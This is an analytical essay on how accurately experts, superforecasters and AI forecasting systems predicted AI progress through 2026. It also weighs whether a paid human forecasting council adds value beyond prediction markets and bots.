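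People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. This may be because the two groups disagree less about next year's scores than about what a high score means for the economy.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, giving the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score it. On weapons, many respondents were right that AI would struggle to invent new threats, but they underestimated how much it could help people with only basic training.

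### LEAP's forecasts and what happened

LEAP's forecasters are more senior than AI Digest's respondents, but results had exceeded many of their forecasts for 2026 before the year ended. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of these forecasts with results up to October. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

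The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Panelists typically thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

Forecasts could go out of date while the survey was still open. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks, in hours of a human expert's work, that AI can complete at least 80% of the time. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

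In Todd's view, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. Superforecasters don't always expect slower progress than experts, though. LEAP asked when AI would handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, and the superforecasters' median answer was 2028, while the experts' was 2030.

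LEAP panelists' longer-term views have changed less than these errors might suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

The same survey covered artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected that agreement by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

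Headlines tend to drop the "if so". For the experts, the date by which the overall chance reaches 50% is the date by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. They put 75% at 2065, so the overall date is around 2057. (This treats the medians as one person's beliefs, which is only roughly right.)

Other groups of experts have made much larger revisions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and found that they expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Such a large shift in one year suggests that researchers were not confident in the earlier date, or that they had learned a great deal from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

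### Mathematics and biology

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, Todd reports. OpenAI announced its model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. LEAP's median expert had given a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and Todd had given 7%. Todd says he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

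The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The survey asked when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most thought this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, very soon after the survey ended.

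This error also affected the experts' risk estimates. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Someone who read only the 0.3% would have had a figure that was already too low, judging by the experts' own answers.

### Why the errors mostly ran one way

Some forecasters started from old numbers. The AI Digest survey gave the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the old figure, and the same multiple of the newer one would have been about $22 billion. The outdated baseline therefore accounts for about 40% of the $14.4 billion shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold and many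 respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' first forecasts gave a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% on MATH by 2024. A model called Minerva had raised the record from 7% to 50% around the time those forecasts were due, and many of the superforecasters probably hadn't heard about it. One participant in Steinhardt's contest thought that displaying the current score on Hypermind also drew less informed forecasters toward that score.

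Reading a curve as a straight line makes progress look slower than it is. Todd came to think of a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Scores can't double past 100%, so doubling the ratio of solved to unsolved problems works better. Starting at 2%, five such doublings give about 40%. A forecaster who saw the first two-point rise and added two points for each later step would have predicted 12%.

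Many people also expected recent progress to fall back to an older, slower trend. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two trends. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made a similar compromise a year later. She writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the best model in January 2026 could do five-hour software tasks about half the time. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, and she set her forecast at 24 because progress might have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated that a newer model could do 12-hour tasks, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

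Shared caution is harder to demonstrate. Forecasting tournaments reward people for expecting little to change, as the success of the no-change rule shows, and superforecasters earned their reputations in such tournaments. People may also be embarrassed to predict something that sounds like science fiction. When forecasters are all cautious for the same reason, taking the median of their forecasts doesn't correct for it.

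Some errors came from guesses about companies rather than technology. Several respondents expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench because a model that is good at hacking would attract regulators, but the laboratories published them.

### Where forecasters expected too much

The AI Digest respondents expected the share of Americans worried about technology to reach 2%, about three times the real figure. A few predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety fears to dominate the news. On SWE-Bench Verified, some argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve. That reasoning would have made forecasts more accurate elsewhere, but the SWE-Bench Verified score was seven points below the median forecast.

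The most useful counterexample is *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomized trial with 153 novices. Half of the novices could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models. Over eight weeks, the novices tried three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, such as keeping human cells alive.

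| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI made no measurable difference to the success rate, which the forecasters had expected it to more than double. The year's models could match virologists on a written test, but this didn't make novices more skilled in the lab.

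The superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists the least. The superforecasters may have done well because they tend to guess low and the answer was low, rather than because forecasting skill matters more than knowledge. They also gave low estimates on the AI benchmarks, where they did worse than experts.

Even forecasters known for bold predictions have overestimated some AI developments and underestimated others. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. But in the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while by Todd's account Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

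Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and so far they have been right.

### How far to trust the record

These studies contain far fewer independent tests than questions. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament all depended on language models improving, so anyone who failed to predict that improvement would be wrong on all four. The formula for members who share sources also applies to questions. If the errors on AI Digest's five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure), the five benchmarks would count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.7), or about 1.3, independent questions.

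The choice of questions also makes results more likely to exceed forecasts. Organizers pick benchmarks that are new, hard and attracting attention, because forecasting a score that has stopped changing isn't useful. Most ask forecasters to predict the best score achieved by a given date, which can't be lower than the current best. A forecast close to the current best can therefore be too low but hardly ever much too high.

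Some benchmarks are very small. One is the set of hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench Pro, on which GPT-5.2 soon scored 33% after LEAP's median expert had expected 14% for 2026. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that this set has 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier leaders had solved one each, but they had solved different ones, three in all. So the experts were off by about three problems. (Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025. The problems change from time to time, which may explain the difference.)

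Reviews written before a deadline are also lopsided, because they can identify forecasts that were too low but not ones that were too high. If a score has passed a December forecast by October, the forecast was too low, but a score still below the forecast has two more months to reach it. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, but that won't be clear until the new year.

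Most of the reviewers had a stake in the result. Steinhardt graded a contest he had entered and ranked himself joint first, Todd reviewed a panel he belongs to, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario. They are open about this, and Todd and Cotra mostly report their own failures. But people who argue that AI is moving fast may find underestimates of its progress more interesting than overestimates.

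Panels have clearly underestimated AI's test scores, since several groups did so over several years. The evidence that they underestimate AI's effects on the world is much weaker. The revenue results support that claim, but the results on public concern and the laboratory trial are evidence against it. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) found a related difference in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical forecasts held up well, but most of its forecasts about politics and culture didn't.

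### Correcting for a known bias

A council that knows about this record may want to raise its forecasts. The simplest way is to multiply, and the AI Digest results show what can go wrong. Suppose someone had decided in advance that panels are too cautious, and had tripled the ratio of solved to unsolved problems in each median forecast:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | After tripling the ratio | Result |
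|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 96% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 83% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 82% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 67% | 40.7% |

With the correction, the Cybench forecast would have been almost perfect, but the average error would have risen from 10 points to 13. A correction factor of about 1.3 fits these four results best on average, but without Cybench the best factor is 1.02, which is almost no correction. A bias that was obvious in 2022 had nearly disappeared from this group's benchmark forecasts by 2025, perhaps because the respondents had read about the earlier failures.

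One striking result can also lead forecasters to overcorrect. Before o3 came out, the AI Digest respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result. After o3 raised the record from 2% to about 25%, the median forecast was about 10% too high.

The laboratory trial may have caused a larger overcorrection. When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result, most lowered their expectations for a repeat with newer models. Their median prediction for novices with AI in 2026 was 7%, and half of their answers were between 6% and 7.5%. But the published result of 5.2% matches four successes among 77 people, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%. Predictions that close to the trial's result look like anchoring, especially as the models have improved since.

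It is safer to correct the inputs. The organizer can check every baseline on the morning the questions go out, plot past scores on a scale that doesn't turn steady progress into a misleading curve, and show what the older and newer trends each imply. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) made this kind of correction in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* after coding progressed faster than they expected. They added the new models' results and shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. They also listed their reasons, so readers can undo any step they disagree with.

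If a council adjusts its final numbers, it should set the rule before seeing the forecasts and publish the unadjusted figures next to the adjusted ones. It should apply the rule only to the kind of question it has a record on. For example, a council that has tended to underestimate benchmark results should not raise its forecasts about Congress for that reason. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking the calibration of researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately, and a council could do the same for its members.

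Members who can't decide between two trends should report both. A time horizon of three hours would grow to about 14 hours in a year if it doubled every 5.5 months, and to 24 hours if it doubled every four months. A member who thinks the trends are equally likely might write down the average, 19 hours, which neither trend predicts. It is more honest to give both figures with a 50% chance for each, and the result will show which trend to use the following year.

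## What a council adds beyond markets, AI forecasters and a single analyst

A ten-member council paid at LEAP's rates would cost about $1,700 per story, or roughly $300 per question, and take two or three days. The most successful bots in a late-2025 forecasting tournament spent about $1.40 per question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by Metaculus. Looking up a market price is free, and a single analyst can answer the same afternoon. A council is worth paying for only if it improves on these cheaper and faster options, and AI forecasters have improved a lot in the past year.

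### AI forecasters in 2026

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, draws half its questions from regularly updated data, such as stock prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute could no longer statistically distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models.

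The institute calculated a p-value of 0.41 for this system. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The result is therefore not good evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove equal accuracy. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

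In the Metaculus tournaments between the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters, the score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. Wilson gives the averages so far:

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
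| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 99.7% as much. Metaculus published the summer result on December 1, 2026, and the professionals' lead is far too small to rule out luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

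These professionals worked somewhat like a council. They had three days for each question in the spring tournament and could see each other's forecasts and comments, as Metaculus explains in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). The bots had an hour and a half. But the professionals were generalists, so the result doesn't show how bots would compare with a council of AI specialists on questions about AI.

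Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring Cup, and on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026) calls these more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests, although he works with Preseen and might be expected to play them up. The fall Cup runs until January 1, 2027, and has no final result yet.

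### Short horizons and copied prices

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raises several reasonable objections to the benchmark, though the company sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the argument. The benchmark's questions look ahead from a week to ten years, but most of those with answers so far had short horizons and came from regular data series. In 2024 the superforecasters also answered many questions under time pressure and without working in teams. In a later complaint, in July, the company cited Metaculus as saying that professionals always beat bots "by a large margin", but that stopped being true with the spring results.

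Good Judgment also points to AI forecasters copying market prices. When ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 the current market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and 26 of its 122 answers matched the price exactly. A model can score well by copying an accurate market, but readers could look up those prices themselves.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how much forecasters add to the market price. Of 527 ForecastBench entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price on the day the forecasts were due, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Forecasters were at a disadvantage because the price they saw was ten days older. But simple models that the institute ran itself fell short of even that older price. On a scale where 50 means always answering 50% and 100 is perfect, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with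 it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market. Both pass the test without the correction, and Dominus thinks leaving it out is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is weaker for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for topping the leaderboard and Dominus then tested it on largely the same questions. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 market questions, against 0.100 for the market. They had also seen the older market price, so they seem to have improved on it.

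A June preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), likewise finds that superforecasters added much more information that the price lacked than language models did, though it had only one round of human forecasts. Some anecdotes point the other way. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a startup founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes the claim, but founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about them.

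When a question has an active market, the council should start from the market price and try to improve on it. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Few traders want to bet on technical details such as OpenAI's pretraining loss, so most questions that test an interpretation of AI news have no market.

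### Do language models benefit from deliberation?

If discussion makes human groups more accurate, it might do the same for a group of language models for a few dollars. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Paul Schneider and Amalie Schramm tested this on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each group consisted of either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or three copies of one of them. Members of a group received either the same background notes or different ones. The table shows the scores of each group's median forecast before and after its members read each other's reasons.

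| Group | Background notes | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same | 0.162 | 0.153 |
| Different models | Different | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Copies of one model | Same | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Copies of one model | Different | 0.169 | 0.170 |

Different models improved a little and copies did not, perhaps because copies make the same mistakes. Only the result in the top row is statistically significant (p = 0.014), and it would narrowly miss the 0.0125 threshold set by a standard correction for four tests. The improvement was about 4% on the study's main measure of accuracy.

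The experiment couldn't show whether models benefit from sharing facts with each other, because the background notes didn't noticeably improve even the first forecasts. The question is important because sharing facts is one of the main reasons people hold discussions.

### Scalable Delphi

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts and the facilitator in a Delphi study with language models. Each panel had five members, all the same model with different instructions, such as to answer as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

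Lorenz and Fritz first had the panels estimate a quantity they could check: how often an AI agent succeeded on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the other agents' results. With the two leading models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and an average error of about 5 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The estimates became much worse when the names of the agents and benchmarks were hidden, so the panels were using prior information about the agents and not just patterns in the numbers.

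Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies. In one, two panels of cybersecurity experts had estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with AI help. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by 5 points on average, so it must have differed from the other by at least 11.6 points. How closely GPT-5.1 agreed with experts therefore depends on which panel it is compared with.

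The models matched experts less closely on distant or open-ended quantities. The experts' median estimate was that melting ice sheets would add 120 millimeters to sea levels by 2050 under strong warming. Both models' medians were about 65 millimeters.

Agreement with human experts shows that a model panel can sometimes predict what such experts would say, which makes it useful for a first draft or for deciding which questions need people. The agreement doesn't show that either is right, especially as language models learn partly from what experts have written and may pick up their mistakes. For example, a model panel that reproduced the human forecasts for the laboratory trial with novices would have been just as wrong.

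Agreement within a model panel means even less. In one of the repeated studies, panelists based on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round and only 0.5 points after feedback. Panelists with the same instructions but different underlying models still differed by 4.4 points. For a cheap check on uncertainty, using several companies' models is therefore better than assigning one model five roles.

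### The claimed advantages of a human council

People suggest that a human council can do several things that AI can't do, or can't do as well. Few of these claims have been tested.

| Claimed advantage | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Unpublished knowledge | Indirect |
| Noticing a badly posed question | Weak, from a few trials |
| Explaining mechanisms | Little on whether the explanations are right |
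| Conditional forecasts | Some, but about a year old |
| Long-range forecasts | Almost none for either side |
| Legitimacy with decision-makers | Mostly opinion |

Someone who has trained large models at a laboratory has unpublished knowledge that no AI system can find by searching the web. The Metaculus synthesis found no study of how well bots forecast an organization's internal affairs from its internal documents. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual mixed sets of questions leave out the data and tools specialists rely on, and so may make AI look more ready than it is. These gaps in the evidence about AI don't show that councils do better.

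According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies predicted recent progress better than outside experts or superforecasters did. They may have used inside knowledge, or they may just be optimists who did well in a period of fast progress. An analyst could call an insider without convening a council, so the council adds something only if its members learn more from the insider than the analyst would, for example by asking better questions.

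**A council can notice a badly posed question.** When Good Judgment tried using AI to write forecasting questions, the questions relied on data that didn't exist, had ambiguous resolution criteria and missed the political context. This evidence comes only from the company's own trials, reported in April 2026.

Lorenz and Fritz give a clearer example from a ransomware study. One task listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Respondents were meant to estimate the size of the payment if the victim pays. Four of the five panelists in each model panel started by multiplying the two figures, which gives $165,000, while the human experts' answers fit the intended meaning. When Lorenz and Fritz made the wording explicit, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

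Humans miss such problems too, as LEAP's question about rapid progress shows. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the models' reasoning. Before sending a draft question to a council, an organizer could have models answer it and read their reasoning, since some members may misread the question as a model does.

**Explaining mechanisms.** De Neufville argues that a probability alone is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why something is likely and what would change it. He thinks AI can provide this. In the ransomware study, GPT-5.1's rationales were about three times as long as the experts', but that doesn't make them correct. Lorenz and Fritz also sorted the human and AI rationales by the kinds of reasoning they contained, and this explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates. So neither human nor AI rationales may reveal much about where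 a number came from. A better test of an explanation is whether it correctly predicts something else.

A council relies on conditional forecasts to test interpretations. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke with in November thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute expects better measurements within a few months.

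AI does have an advantage here because it can consider far more cases. If ten yes-or-no factors might affect an outcome, there are 1,024 combinations, and no council will forecast them all. Working through them might help separate causes from coincidences, though nobody has shown how well this works. The institute plans to study it with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

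**Long-range forecasts.** Few long-range questions have been resolved, so neither human nor AI forecasters have much of a record on them. The two models' panels disagreed by a factor of 2.6 about the ice sheets' effect in 2300 under strong warming. Human and AI forecasters have made the same mistake about AI itself. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that AI solved one in September.

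A council may add legitimacy, because its members can put their names to a forecast, answer questions at a hearing and take the blame if they are wrong. It seems plausible that officials would take such a forecast more seriously than one from an AI system, though Alexander says it's hard to get politicians to take any forecasts seriously. Researchers could test this by giving officials the same forecast and reasons, labeled at random as coming from a council or an AI system, and comparing what they decide. Legitimacy is only useful if the forecast is good, since a wrong forecast does more damage when it comes from a respected council than when it comes from an AI system everyone ignores.

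Council members will probably use AI themselves. The Metaculus synthesis cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. The realistic comparison is therefore between AI alone and a council that uses AI. But if all ten members consult the same system, their first estimates will no longer be independent, so each should write down an estimate before consulting it.

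### How to measure the gain

The simplest test is to record the analyst's forecast before and after the council meets, and score both. An AI forecast made from the same briefing shows what the organizer could have had for a dollar or two. For each question, the organizer would save:

1. the analyst's forecast before the council meets, and the market price if there is one
2. an AI forecast, which the analyst and the members don't see
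3. the council's final forecast
4. the analyst's forecast after reading the council's report
5. a new AI forecast made at the same time as the analyst's last one

The second AI forecast is needed because news can arrive while the council is working. In Dominus's data, market prices had a Brier score of 0.084 ten days before the forecasts were due and a better score, 0.077, on the due date. Without the second AI forecast, the council would get credit for improvements that came from waiting.

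The analyst might also improve just by thinking again. To check for this, the organizer could send a random half of the stories to the council and have the analyst reconsider the rest with only the AI forecast.

The gain on each question is the analyst's Brier score before the council minus the score afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real average gain at the usual 5% significance level, the organizer needs about this many independent questions:

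n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the gain / average gain)²

With an average gain of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2, this comes to 7.84 × 25 = 196 questions. At five questions a month, that takes more than three years, and longer if several questions are about the same story.

Even these figures assume a very good council. Suppose the analyst says 70% when the true chance is 50%, and the council corrects this to 50%. The score improves by 0.24 (from 0.49 to 0.25) if the event doesn't happen and gets worse by 0.16 (from 0.09 to 0.25) if it does. The average gain is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the example describes a council that correctly moves the analyst by 20 points every time. If the corrections were only 10 points, the average gain would be 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.1, and the organizer would need 784 questions, or 13 years.

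Schneider and Schramm's experiment also had too few questions. Their best group of models gained 0.009, with a standard deviation of 0.051. Detecting that gain reliably would take about 250 questions, and they had 202. Several councils could get an answer sooner by asking the same kinds of questions and pooling their results.

### What can be judged sooner

The organizer can see within a month or two how far the council moves the analyst's forecasts. Moving a forecast by two percentage points changes its Brier score by at most 0.04, and usually by much less. So if the council typically moves forecasts by only a point or two, the organizer can tell without waiting three years that it isn't improving them much. Large changes are harder to interpret because they could be in the wrong direction.

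Errors of fact are quicker to check than forecasts. The organizer can first correct the errors an AI system finds in the analyst's draft, then count the further errors that the council finds. For example, a member might point out that a "sevenfold" speedup refers to one company's loss on its own code. Someone outside the council should check each correction against the source, since members can be wrong.

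The organizer can also count the questions that members rewrite and test whether the new versions are better. Outsiders who don't know which version came from the council can restate each one in their own words. If they misunderstand the old version but not the new one, the council has prevented a misunderstanding that might have ruined the forecast. An AI system should rewrite the same questions for comparison.

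It helps to agree in advance on what would justify continuing the council. Twelve stories at $1,700 each would cost about $20,000. If the council caught four important errors that the AI system had missed, and did nothing else useful, catching each error would have cost about $5,000. That might be a low price for a government about to pass a law but far too high for a newsletter.
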